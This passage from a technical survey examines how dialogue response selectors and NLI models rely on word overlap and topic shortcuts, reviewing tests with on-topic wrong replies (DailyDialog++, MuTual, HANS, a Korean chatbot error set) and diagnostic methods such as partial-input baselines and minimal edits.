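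Their own model, DEB, is a BERT cross-encoder with further pretraining on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges. RUBER uses GRUs to measure how closely a reply relates to the context, and RUBER-Large is a bigger version. BERT+DNN takes BERT's vectors for the individual words, max-pools them separately for context and reply, and passes the results to a small network. All four had learned from right replies and random negatives. The table gives the share of right replies that each model accepted:

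| Change to the right reply | DEB | RUBER-Large | RUBER | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 93.5% |
| Words jumbled | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| Words reversed | 60.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Only nouns kept | 60.1% | 27.9% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Common function words removed | 85.8% | 73.6% | 69.6% | 29.3% |

All four models accepted most of the jumbled replies. DEB was the most sensitive to word order, but it still accepted more than two-thirds of them. Sai and colleagues suggest that BERT+DNN accepted them because its max-pooling step does not explicitly represent word order. Some information about order may survive, however, since BERT's vector for each word already reflects the words around it.

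DEB accepted 60.1% of replies reduced to their nouns, which suggests that a few topic words were often enough for it. The RUBER models rejected most of these replies, and BERT+DNN rejected them all. BERT+DNN also rejected most replies without function words such as "the" and "of", so its scores depended on more than topic words. But its rejections may have little to do with coherence. Removing words can only lower the maximum over a reply's words or leave it unchanged, so shortening a reply may change its pooled vector a great deal.

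These tests also lack a comparison with wrong replies. If DEB also accepted 60% of noun lists from unrelated conversations, its result would show that it tolerates lists, not that it relies on topic. Jumbled replies almost never occur in the training data, so training does little to determine how a model scores them.

### Scrambled histories in models that write replies

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, scrambled the context instead of the reply. They studied models that write replies word by word, and used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted the true reply before and after the scrambling. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

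On DailyDialog, the source of the conversations in DailyDialog++, a small transformer had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words within every turn raised it by only 0.15, shuffling the turns by 0.82, and removing all the nouns by 2.60. The transformer depended much more on the nouns in the context than on the order of the words or turns. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it may have treated a turn much like an unordered bag of words.

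An LSTM without attention had the opposite pattern on the same data. Its perplexity of 32.90 rose by 3.37 when the words were out of order but by only 1.06 when the nouns were missing. Even so, scrambling the context did not always change the output. In one example, a customer in a shop asks for a silk coat and the assistant points out the handmade ones. An LSTM with attention wrote "How much is it?" whether or not the words of the conversation were in order.

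The transformer had two layers and no pretraining, so its results may not carry over to BERT, which has 12 layers or more. A small rise in perplexity may not be a fault, because the words of a conversation may predict the next turn almost as well in any order. But these models learned only from true replies, with no negatives, so random negatives cannot be the only reason a dialogue model makes little use of word order.

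## Tests with wrong replies that stay on topic

A high score against random negatives does not show whether a selector can recognize coherence. Researchers therefore built tests in which some or all of the wrong candidates are on topic. A selector that relies on topic should score near chance when the wrong replies are about as close to the context as the right one, and below chance when they are closer. A score below chance is stronger evidence of this reliance, because a selector that had learned too little would also score near chance.

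### A turn copied from the conversation

In 2020, Whang and colleagues modified the Ubuntu test by replacing one random negative in each list of ten candidates with a turn copied at random from the context. They left the original turn in the conversation because a selector might need it to choose the right reply. Each list then held the right reply, the copied turn and eight random negatives, so a random guess would still be right 10% of the time.

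They tried four selectors, all trained on random negatives in the usual way. Two used BERT and two used ELECTRA, another pretrained network of similar design. The versions marked with a plus sign had extra pretraining on text from the Ubuntu corpus. The scores are R10@1:

| Selector | Original candidates | One copied turn | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0% | 19.9% | 62.1 |
| BERT+ | 86.2% | 20.3% | 65.9 |
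| ELECTRA | 82.6% | 30.4% | 52.2 |
| ELECTRA+ | 86.1% | 32.9% | 53.2 |
| Average | 84.2% | 25.9% | 58.3 |

The average fall is 58 percentage points, or 69% of the original score. Whang and colleagues report it as 58%.

All four selectors could already rank the right reply above nine random negatives more than 80% of the time. A selector that did this and then chose at random between the right reply and the copied turn would score about 41%, which is a fairer baseline than the 10% chance level. All four scored above 10% but well below 41%, so they ranked the copied turn above the right reply more often than not.

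Whang and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each context 1 if the right reply comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the scores. On the altered lists, the four selectors averaged 0.596. They ranked the right reply first only 25.9% of the time, so they must have ranked it second in at least 54% of contexts. In most of the failures, then, only one candidate beat the right reply, presumably the copied turn.

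The selectors also tended to get worse on the altered lists as training went on. One would expect this if the training loss rewards matching by topic.

The copied turn lowered ELECTRA's score less than BERT's. BERT+ beat plain ELECTRA by 3.6 points on the original lists but lost to it by 10.1 on the altered ones. Whang and colleagues suggest that next-sentence prediction had taught BERT to look for related text instead of the next turn. They also suggest that ELECTRA may grasp context better because of its pretraining, in which a small network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives and ELECTRA learns to spot the replacements. They did not test either explanation.

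The fall also occurs outside Ubuntu. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the test on PersonaChat, where the speakers play assigned characters, as in ConvAI2. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) followed the same procedure in *PNEG*, and the score of a selector trained on random negatives fell from 81.5% to 31.6%.

A copied turn, however, is an extreme kind of wrong reply, one whose words all occur in the context. A selector trained on random negatives also has little chance to learn that repeating a turn is wrong, because the wrong replies in its training data come from other conversations. Some copies may even be acceptable, since a second "thanks" or "ok" can be a good reply. Whang and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen the copied turn.

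### Wrong replies written with the context's words

Sai and colleagues (2020) had annotators write the wrong replies in DailyDialog++. The annotators picked words from the context, or related words such as synonyms, antonyms or words that often occur alongside them, and used them in a reply that did not answer the context. Two other people checked each reply and removed or rewrote any that might pass as acceptable, and one more person made a final check. This produced five on-topic wrong replies for each of 11,429 contexts.

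In one conversation, a speaker claims to be able to do 30 push-ups a minute and calls it "a piece of cake". The other speaker says that this is impossible. The first asks "You mean 30 push-ups?" and the other answers "Yeah!" These are some of the replies that the annotators wrote:

| Right | Wrong |
|---|---|
| "You don't believe me, do you?" | "Push up the window and look out for a minute" |
| "Watch me do it." | "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" |
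| "Start your timer, here we go." | "Are you asking me to do 40 squats?" |

"Watch me do it" shares only "do" and "it" with the conversation, while the reply about the window reuses "push", "up" and "minute" in a different sense. The reply about squats is less clearly wrong.

Sai and colleagues ran three of the models from their jumbled-reply test on these replies, again with a cut-off of 0.5 and no on-topic negatives in training. Each context had five right and five wrong replies, so guessing would be 50% accurate:

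| Model | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, on-topic negatives | Random negatives rejected | On-topic negatives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 88.29% | 66.75% | 89% | 46% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35% | 68.94% | 83% | 56% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% | 60.14% | 56% | 27% |

The last two columns are calculated from each model's accuracy and the share of right replies it accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong replies, accuracy is the average of the share of right replies accepted and the share of wrong replies rejected. DEB accepted more than half of the on-topic wrong replies, and BERT+DNN accepted nearly three-quarters of them.

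Pretraining DEB on more data with random negatives did little to improve its accuracy against on-topic ones. Sai and colleagues extracted 727 million pairs of context and reply from Reddit and added an equal number of random negatives. This extra pretraining raised BERT's accuracy from 72.65% to 84.16% against random negatives, but only from 58.10% to 59.82% against on-topic ones. Training on DailyDialog++ itself, still with random negatives, raised the scores to those in the table.

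The vectors inside DEB changed in a similar way. After the Reddit pretraining, Sai and colleagues measured the clustering of the final-layer vectors that DEB uses to judge replies. They averaged the cosine between each vector and the group's mean, so identical vectors would score 1. The right replies to a context scored 0.89. Adding the random negatives lowered the score to 0.59, but adding the on-topic negatives instead lowered it only to 0.74. The wrong replies that shared the context's words were therefore harder to separate from the right ones.

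Accuracy with a fixed cut-off can still make a selector look worse than it is, because choosing a reply depends on how the selector ranks the candidates. Even the ideal classifier for the invented corpus would have accepted incoherent on-topic replies, although it ranked coherent ones higher.

Lee and colleagues tested rankings by setting one right reply against five wrong ones from DailyDialog++, which makes chance 17%. Their selectors were cross-encoders trained on random negatives. One used RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text and without next-sentence prediction. The table gives the share of contexts for which each selector ranked the right reply first:

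| Selector | Five random negatives | Five on-topic negatives |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5% | 67.4% |
| RoBERTa | 87.9% | 65.8% |
| ELECTRA | 89.3% | 70.5% |

Gupta and colleagues found a similar fall for a poly-encoder, from 84.9% to 68.4%. Selectors trained on random negatives were still right about two-thirds of the time, or four times as often as chance. They must have used something besides topic, but not necessarily coherence. People who have to include particular words in a wrong reply may write odd sentences, which a pretrained network could detect.

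These rankings also cast some doubt on the idea that next-sentence prediction explains BERT's weakness. RoBERTa was not trained on that task, but its score fell by 22.1 points, compared with 19.1 for BERT and 18.8 for ELECTRA. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from the test with copied turns.

Another flaw in DailyDialog++ is that its on-topic negatives are longer than the right replies, averaging 13.8 words against 10.13. This probably did not help models trained only on random negatives, which had no reason to treat length as a sign of a wrong reply, but a selector trained on the on-topic negatives could learn to use it. Sai and colleagues also do not report how well people can tell the right replies from the wrong ones when the replies are unlabelled. They did have people check 500 random negatives, of which 95% were wrong replies, so a few of the labels in the easier test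 are mistaken too.

*DRE* (2025) adapts this method by turning the instructions to annotators into a prompt for a language model, which writes five wrong but on-topic replies for each context in the PersonaChat and TopicalChat datasets.

### Seven kinds of error from a working chatbot

Wrong replies that people write for a test may not resemble the mistakes that chatbots make. In 2021, Han and colleagues examined the log of a Korean chat service, sorted its frequent errors into seven types, and had five annotators write examples of each. The annotators wrote 200 conversations, each with two right replies and several wrong ones, and experts reviewed their work. Pairing every wrong reply with each of the two right replies gave 2,220 test cases. Each case has two candidates, so random guessing would score 50%.

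The baseline selector was a BERT cross-encoder trained on 500,000 pairs, half of them with random negatives. Han and colleagues trained it ten times and averaged the scores:

| Type of error | What is wrong with the reply | Example | Cases | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | It repeats an earlier turn. | A speaker who has said "I'm hungry" is asked what to eat and says it again. | 400 | 12.9% |
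| Negation | An added or missing "not" reverses the meaning. | A speaker agrees that it is freezing by saying that it's "not that cold". | 454 | 36.1% |
| Tense | It puts an event at the wrong time. | "You really enjoyed it", to someone who has yet to see the film | 158 | 41.8% |
| Subject–object | It confuses who did something with whom it was done to. | "Thanks", as if praise for a band's songs were meant for the speaker | 374 | 55.0% |
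| Lexical contradiction | A key word gives way to its opposite or to one that cannot fit. | A speaker agrees that it is freezing by saying that it's "way too hot". | 254 | 41.1% |
| Interrogative word | It asks for something the conversation has already made clear. | "Who's so pretty?", when the other speaker has just named her | 236 | 46.1% |
| Topic | It uses a word that suits the topic but not the situation. | Advice to bring an umbrella on a sunny day | 344 | 50.7% |

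The baseline scored 39.4% overall, compared with 86.4% against nine random negatives. It did worse than guessing on five of the seven types and much worse on repetition, where it chose the repeated turn about seven times out of eight. On topic errors, it did no better than guessing.

Overlap explains the result for repetition but probably not all the others. Replacing "cold" with "hot" in a reply about freezing weather removes a shared word, so a rule that counted shared words would favour the original reply. The other results may partly come from how the replies were paired. A wrong reply that annotators made by altering a right one would be about as close to the context as the original. But it was also compared with the conversation's other right reply, which might be short and have few topic words. Scoring the two kinds of pair separately would show whether the pairing affected the results.

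Han and colleagues also built a test that imitates a working chatbot more directly. For each context, a bi-encoder retrieved the ten closest utterances from their collection, and three people judged whether each one made sense as a reply. On average, 4.4 of the ten did, so picking one at random would give a sensible reply 44% of the time. The baseline selector put a sensible reply first in only 36.2% of contexts, which is worse than chance, though Han and colleagues do not remark on this. Its true performance may be lower still, because they chose which saved version of each model to report by its score on this same test.

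The hand-written cases don't measure how often a selector goes wrong in general. Han and colleagues chose error types that a real service had made, so the test concentrates on known weak points. Many of the 2,220 cases share a conversation, so the test covers fewer distinct conversations than that number suggests. The conversations are also short, averaging 2.9 turns. Some of the difficulty may be particular to Korean, because speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence and the listener has to infer who did what.

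### Replies that require reasoning

*MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts English listening exams for Chinese high-school students. In these exams, students hear a conversation and choose one of three answers to a question about it. Annotators cut each conversation off after the clues to the answer, then rewrote the correct option as the right reply and the other two as wrong replies. They also wrote a third wrong reply based on the correct option. Two inspectors checked the items, and Cui and colleagues discarded any whose answer was in doubt. The dataset has 8,860 items with four candidate replies each, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

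In one item, a man tells a woman that she has left her phone behind and asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says that it is hard to take the whole family out to eat but that his restaurant was perfect. The right reply thanks her for the compliment. In the three wrong replies, he apologizes for her bad evening, says goodbye to a brother, or tells his "honey" to hurry up for dinner. Each would make sense in another conversation. Rejecting them requires working out that she is pleased, that she is a customer, and that he works at the restaurant.

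Cui and colleagues encouraged the annotators to copy phrases from the conversation into the wrong replies. As a result, 10.63% of the words in wrong replies also occur in the context, compared with 9.98% for right replies. Shared words are therefore almost useless for telling them apart. The table gives the share of test items for which each selector ranked the right reply first:

| Selector | Score |
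|---|---|
| People | 93.8% |
| RoBERTa | 71.3% |
| BERT | 64.8% |
| GPT-2, without further training | 33.2% |
| SMN | 29.9% |
| TF-IDF | 27.9% |
| Two LSTMs, one for context and one for reply | 26.0% |
| Blind pick | 25.0% |
| DAM | 24.1% |

Cui and colleagues had GPT-2, a model that writes text, choose the reply that made the whole conversation most probable. SMN and DAM had both scored above 70% on Ubuntu, which has ten candidates per item instead of the four used here. On this test, RoBERTa did far better than either. It ranked the right reply in its top two for 89.2% of items, but it trailed people by more than 22 percentage points on first choices.

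The near-chance scores of SMN and DAM are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem. Cui and colleagues trained these models on MuTual itself, which has on-topic negatives, but with only about 7,100 items, compared with a million pairs on Ubuntu. Their failure shows that they could not learn this kind of reasoning from so little data. It does not show what they learn from random negatives. BERT and RoBERTa had the advantage of pretraining. Some items also require skills that have little to do with dialogue, such as subtracting six hours from five o'clock.

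Cui and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they removed the conversation. RoBERTa still picked the right reply 43.7% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Something in the wording of the replies must reveal many of the answers, perhaps because the annotators wrote right and wrong replies slightly differently. Only the difference between 43.7% and the 71.3% RoBERTa scored with the conversation clearly depends on the conversation. The order of the turns mattered even less, since shuffling them lowered the accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that compares all four candidates together by only 3.8%.

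A second version of the test, MuTual-plus, is relevant to the opposite problem, in which a selector overlooks a good reply that has no topic words. It replaces one candidate in each item with a safe reply such as "Could you repeat that?" The safe reply is correct only if it replaced the original correct answer. People scored 93.0%, almost the same as on the original test. RoBERTa scored 62.6% after training on items of this kind and 55.8% after training only on the original items. It may have got the lower score by choosing the safe reply too rarely or too often, and the overall score does not distinguish these errors.

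### Choosing wrong replies for a test

In *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020), Sato, Akama and colleagues wanted a quick way to compare systems that write replies. They assumed that a system able to write good replies can also choose them, and they looked for wrong candidates that would make this choice a useful test. Randomly picked candidates were often too easy to reject, and some, such as "I don't know", were acceptable replies to almost anything.

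Sato and colleagues searched film and television subtitles for ten utterances with content words similar to those in the right reply. Five people then rated each utterance from 1 to 5 as a reply, or gave it 0 if it was ungrammatical. The researchers removed any utterance that three or more people rated at least 3, and any that three or more marked as ungrammatical. They also dropped contexts whose recorded reply got poor ratings. This left 1,019 questions, each with one right reply and three wrong ones.

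In one question, someone asks a stranger to take a picture, the stranger asks which button to press, and the first speaker points to the button. The right reply is "Do I have to focus it?" The wrong ones include "Do not lose your focus!" and "But I do have ninja focus." All the candidates contain "focus", so the word cannot help a system choose among them.

To check the method, Sato and colleagues tried TF-IDF, which picked the right reply for 67.1% of the questions when the wrong candidates were random and 46.1% when they were the selected ones. Word matching was much less useful against the selected candidates but still beat chance, which is 25%. This is probably because the search chose wrong replies that resembled the right reply, not the context, so the right reply often still shared more words with the conversation. Matching the wrong replies to the context as well would make the test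 stricter.

They then ranked ten reply-writing systems by how well they chose replies and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings of the systems' own replies. The correlation between the rankings was 0.48 with the selected candidates. With random candidates, it averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 across 100 random draws. The small gain in the average means little with only ten systems. The wide variation is more important, because one set of random candidates may produce a sensible ranking while another, made the same way, produces an almost arbitrary one.

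### Filtering out copied turns

A chatbot's designers might reasonably object that copied turns are easy to filter out, since the program can compare each candidate with the earlier turns and delete any that match. This filter would remove the added candidate from every list in the test by Whang and colleagues, and the exact repeats from the test by Han and colleagues.

A filter that rejects copies of earlier turns would leave most of the other errors in place. With the 400 repetition cases removed from the Korean test, the baseline scores 45.2% on the remaining 1,820, which is still below chance. The wrong replies in DailyDialog++ reuse words from the context in new sentences, so they are not copies of earlier turns. A stricter filter could reject every candidate with high word overlap, but in MuTual the right and wrong replies share almost the same proportion of their words with the conversation,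 so any cut-off would remove many of both. A word filter would also miss the replies about "ninja focus" and losing one's focus, because the word "focus" never occurs in the conversation about the camera.

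## How to tell a shortcut from a useful cue

Word overlap often helps identify the right reply, as TF-IDF's score on Ubuntu shows, so a selector should give shared words some weight. The selector goes wrong when it gives them so much weight that they outweigh clear signs that a reply makes no sense.

A selector can score low against on-topic negatives without relying on keyword or topic shortcuts. Suppose someone offers a traveller a lift to the station, and the selector prefers the reply "I can give you a lift to the station" to "Yes please, that would help". It may be following the shared words, or it may be guessing because it cannot work out who has the car. The test may also be faulty, if the "wrong" reply is acceptable.

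Most methods for separating these causes come from research on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In response selection, the context corresponds to the premise and a candidate response to the hypothesis.

### Models that see only part of the input

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of another, MultiNLI. If the hypotheses alone held no clues to the label, it would have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given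 label, and the label affected their choice of words and the length of their sentences. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction, and half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

The equivalent in dialogue is a model that sees the candidate responses but not the conversation. RoBERTa's result on MuTual without the conversation points to a fault in the test.

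An overlap-only model works in a similar way. Its inputs are a few Jaccard similarities, like those in the small model Han and colleagues used for debiasing. Its accuracy measures how well overlap predicts the right reply in a given dataset. TF-IDF, which scored close to chance on MuTual, is a rough substitute.

Neither kind of model shows what a full selector does, because a selector that also sees the conversation may not use the same clues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it, so its score describes the dataset.

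A low score from a reply-only model doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label, but neither word alone helped predict it. A model that saw both sentences could use the code to score 100%, while one that saw only the hypothesis could not. Similarly, a reply-only model cannot detect overlap between the context and the reply because it never sees the context.

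A model given the full input may also do little better than one given only part of it. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder inference dataset, RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% with both sentences and 42.6% and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone. Either a very hard test or poor training data could explain this. A model trained on the same data scored about 86% on MultiNLI, which suggests that the test was hard.

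Another approach is to examine which words a trained model relies on. Du and colleagues found that in 25.3% of MultiNLI examples, the word that most influenced BERT was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label. Their measure of association favours common words, however, so a word picked at random from each example might often be in that 5% too.

### Splitting a test by whether the cue works

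Gururangan and colleagues called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it got it wrong. Three full models scored 92% to 93% on the easy SNLI items but only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the hard items may also be harder in other ways, and the models still got about twice as many of them right as they would have by guessing.

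McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided much of this problem in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by writing their own items. Their test, HANS, has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the templates. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

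They trained four models on MultiNLI. The table gives the results for the ten templates that test overlap in its simplest form, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM, which uses LSTMs | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses grammatical structure | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% |

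These models almost always answered "entailed", whereas a model that merely lacked a skill and guessed evenly would score about 50% in both HANS columns.

A simple formula separates preference from skill. Suppose a model follows overlap on a share w of the items, and on the rest it is right with probability a. Its accuracy is then

w + (1 − w)a where overlap points to the right answer, and

(1 − w)a where it points to the wrong one.

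The difference between the two scores is w. For BERT, w is 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79, and a is 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76. For DA, w is 0.98 and a is 0.5, so it does no better than chance on the few items where it does not follow overlap. The formula assumes that a is the same for both kinds of item, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the test itself was flawed. Crowd workers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on non-entailed ones, and three linguists averaged 97%. The items were hard for untrained readers, but word overlap did not bias them towards answering "entailed".

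To test whether the models lacked the skill, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on both kinds of item. In another run, they left out six of the 30 templates, including the one that swaps subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. BERT's accuracy on that template still rose from 0% to 100%. BERT could probably already track who did what, but its original training rarely required this, because MultiNLI has 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it.

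The extra examples could also teach a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues removed the entailed passive sentences from these examples but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

A dialogue test can be split the same way, into items where the right reply has the higher overlap and items where a wrong reply does. A large difference in accuracy between the two groups would suggest that the model relies on overlap. Low accuracy in both would suggest a missing skill or a faulty test, and people's scores on the same items would help tell which.

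### Minimal edits

Splitting a test compares different items, which may differ in more than overlap. A minimal edit changes one item just enough to change the right answer. Suppose the friend in the train example had asked "Could I get a lift to the station?" instead of "Do you need a lift to the station?" Then "I can give you a lift to the station" is the good reply and "Yes please, that would help" makes no sense. The Jaccard similarities stay at 0.375 and 0. An overlap-only model must therefore choose the same reply both times and get one wrong, so a selector that gets both right must be using something besides overlap.

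Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, applied this method to 600 inference items. They chose items that a simple model could solve from the target sentence alone or from individual words, then edited the rest of each item so that the correct label changed. In one item, they changed a girl walking an ox through a field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from a contradiction to an entailment. A RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary data, which still contained the clues, gave the new label about three-quarters of the time. A model that used only words and short phrases gave it for 16% of the SNLI items and 24.3% of the rest.

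Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score from a partial-input model is a warning sign, not proof that the full model ignores the context. However, accuracy was 90% for items edited from contradiction to entailment but only 42% for those edited from neutral to entailment. Writing edits by hand is also slow and can introduce new clues.

Elazar and colleagues automated a cruder version, replacing the premise with a random one from another item. Two unrelated sentences should almost always get the neutral label, so a model that still answers "entailed" or "contradicted" is probably ignoring the premise. They tested models on ten datasets this way and found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. The equivalent test for a selector is to swap in another conversation and check whether the selector still accepts the same reply. This would expose a selector that judges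 replies by their wording alone, but not one that relies on words shared with the conversation, because a random conversation removes those words along with the coherence.

### Frequent phrases in booking conversations

*Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies several of these ideas to MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, tourist attractions and trains. The systems write replies instead of selecting them, and must name the right entities, such as a particular hotel, from a database. Entity F1 measures this from 0 to 100, and both wrong and missing entities lower the score.

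One study trained two existing systems on full conversations and again on conversations cut down to frequent phrases. For example, "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" became "I need to". Entity F1 fell only from 35.80 to 34.33 for SimpleTOD, which is built on GPT-2, and from 33.79 to 32.68 for GLMP, an older type of network. On inspection, 87% of the frequent phrases carried little meaning.

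Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems exploit these phrases, but Elazar and colleagues' objection applies here, since the systems trained on phrases are different models from those trained on full conversations. Full conversations may also have added little because the systems mostly named common entities, with ten entities accounting for about 64% of all mentions in the replies. A system that ignored the conversation and always named common entities would have been a useful comparison.

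Their repair applies to a BERT model that fills in the entities after GPT-2 has written a reply with placeholders. They looked for suspect phrases among all three-word sequences, taking the top 10% by one of three measures:

- how often the phrase occurs
- how strongly it is associated with a particular entity (mutual information)
- how much the mix of entities differs between conversations with and without it (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

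They then trained BERT to give a conversation nearly the same vector with and without these phrases, and a different vector from other conversations. This should make the vector depend less on the phrases.

The second part of the repair removes easy training examples. In each round, 100 simple classifiers each learn from a random 30% of the data and predict the rest. The filter drops any example for which at least 75% of the predictions are correct, and it stops when a round removes fewer than 500 examples. Yang and colleagues then retrained BERT's final layer on what remained. The filter mostly removed examples with common entities, which made the mix of entities more even.

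They tested the model on distorted user turns, on a new division of MultiWOZ whose test part shares fewer phrases with the training part (51.2% instead of 82.75%), on a subject left out of training, and on two other datasets. The table compares entity F1 for their model without the repair and with both parts of it, using the divergence measure:

| Test | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
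| Original MultiWOZ test | 36.74 | 30.98 |
| Words paraphrased | 11.33 | 29.89 |
| Words deleted | 12.67 | 29.28 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 15.01 | 29.20 |
| Sentences inserted | 16.47 | 28.69 |
| New division of MultiWOZ | 15.82 | 29.80 |
| Subject left out of training (average of four) | 8.71 | 21.20 |
| SMD dataset | 13.57 | 23.79 |
| SGD dataset | 6.06 | 11.41 |

The repair improved results in every out-of-distribution test and at least roughly doubled F1 in most of them. It also lowered the score on the original test by 5.76 points, or about a sixth. At least some of what it removed was therefore useful on ordinary MultiWOZ conversations, whether or not it was a shortcut.

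The result for the new division is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report that the model without the repair scored 14.49 on its own training data, slightly less than on the test. If it had learned shortcuts from those data, it should have scored much higher on them than on conversations without the familiar phrases. The repaired model scored 15.72 on its training data and 29.80 on the test, and they do not explain the difference. The results on distorted turns and other datasets are better evidence, although scores on another dataset can also fall because its names and subjects are new.

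### Whether out-of-distribution tests reveal shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this problem in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They tested ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset for five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they measured how much each model's accuracy fell between the SQuAD test items the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They then ranked the models by this fall and compared the ranking with the models' scores on five other datasets.

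The middle column below shows how closely the rankings agree, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The last column shows the average drop for a RoBERTa model trained on each dataset instead of on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking | Fall after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.79% |
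| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

A chart in the same paper has slightly lower values for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.81 and 0.76. Three of the five outside datasets ranked the models a little better than SQuAD's own test did, and the other two were far worse. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although its accuracy fell by 4.65% on average when a shortcut did not work, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large.

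One reason is that datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets relied on the same shortcuts as the SQuAD model, sometimes about five times as much. A shortcut that works on both the training data and the outside test can raise the score on both. But models trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on shortcuts, and TriviaQA was also the best test for detecting them, so Štefánik and colleagues found no clear link between how strongly a dataset encourages shortcuts and how well it reveals them.

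The same could easily happen in dialogue. If a selector is trained on Ubuntu and tested on PersonaChat, both with random negatives, the test conversations are new but matching topics still works. How the test's wrong candidates were chosen matters more than whether its conversations come from a new dataset.

The study is less informative about overlap itself. The shortcut closest to it, expecting the answer to contain words from the question, lowered accuracy by at most 1.53% in any of the ten models. Ranking only ten models by such small differences gives little evidence about which test would best expose a selector that relies on overlap.

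### Reading the Korean scores

The error types that Han and colleagues collected show why the distance from chance matters. Guessing scores 50% on average, but its score can differ by luck on a small set of cases. The last column below estimates the margin around 50% that guessing would stay within 95% of the time. The estimate counts each wrong reply once because every wrong reply appears in two cases.

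| Type of error | Baseline score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12.9% | 50 ± 7% |
| Negation | 36.1% | 50 ± 7% |
| Lexical contradiction | 41.1% | 50 ± 9% |
| Tense | 41.8% | 50 ± 11% |
| Interrogative word | 46.1% | 50 ± 9% |
| Topic | 50.7% | 50 ± 7% |
| Subject–object | 55.0% | 50 ± 7% |

Only repetition and negation are clearly below chance, and lexical contradiction is borderline. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider because many cases also share a conversation.

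A missing skill cannot explain a repetition score so far below chance. Ambiguous items cannot either, because they would pull the score towards 50%. Overlap favours the wrong reply in nearly all of these cases, so (1 − w)a in the formula above is about 0.129. This makes w about 0.74 if the selector guessed whenever it was not following overlap, and higher if it did better than guessing.

However, a copied turn matches the context in both words and meaning. Rewording the copy would help separate the two. If "I'm starving" outranked the correct reply as often as a repeated "I'm hungry" did, the selector would be relying on similar content more broadly, not just on shared words.

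The negation score also suggests a preference, but not necessarily for overlap, since adding or removing "not" barely changes the number of shared words.

The scores near 50% for subject–object, topic and interrogative-word errors could mean that the selector lacks a skill, but they could also come from reliance on overlap. A selector that always picks the reply with more overlap would also score 50% if that reply is right in half of the cases. Splitting each error type by which reply has more overlap would distinguish the two explanations, because a selector that follows overlap would score near 100% when the right reply has more overlap and near 0% when the wrong reply does.

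## Failures with new candidates, new conversations and hostile text

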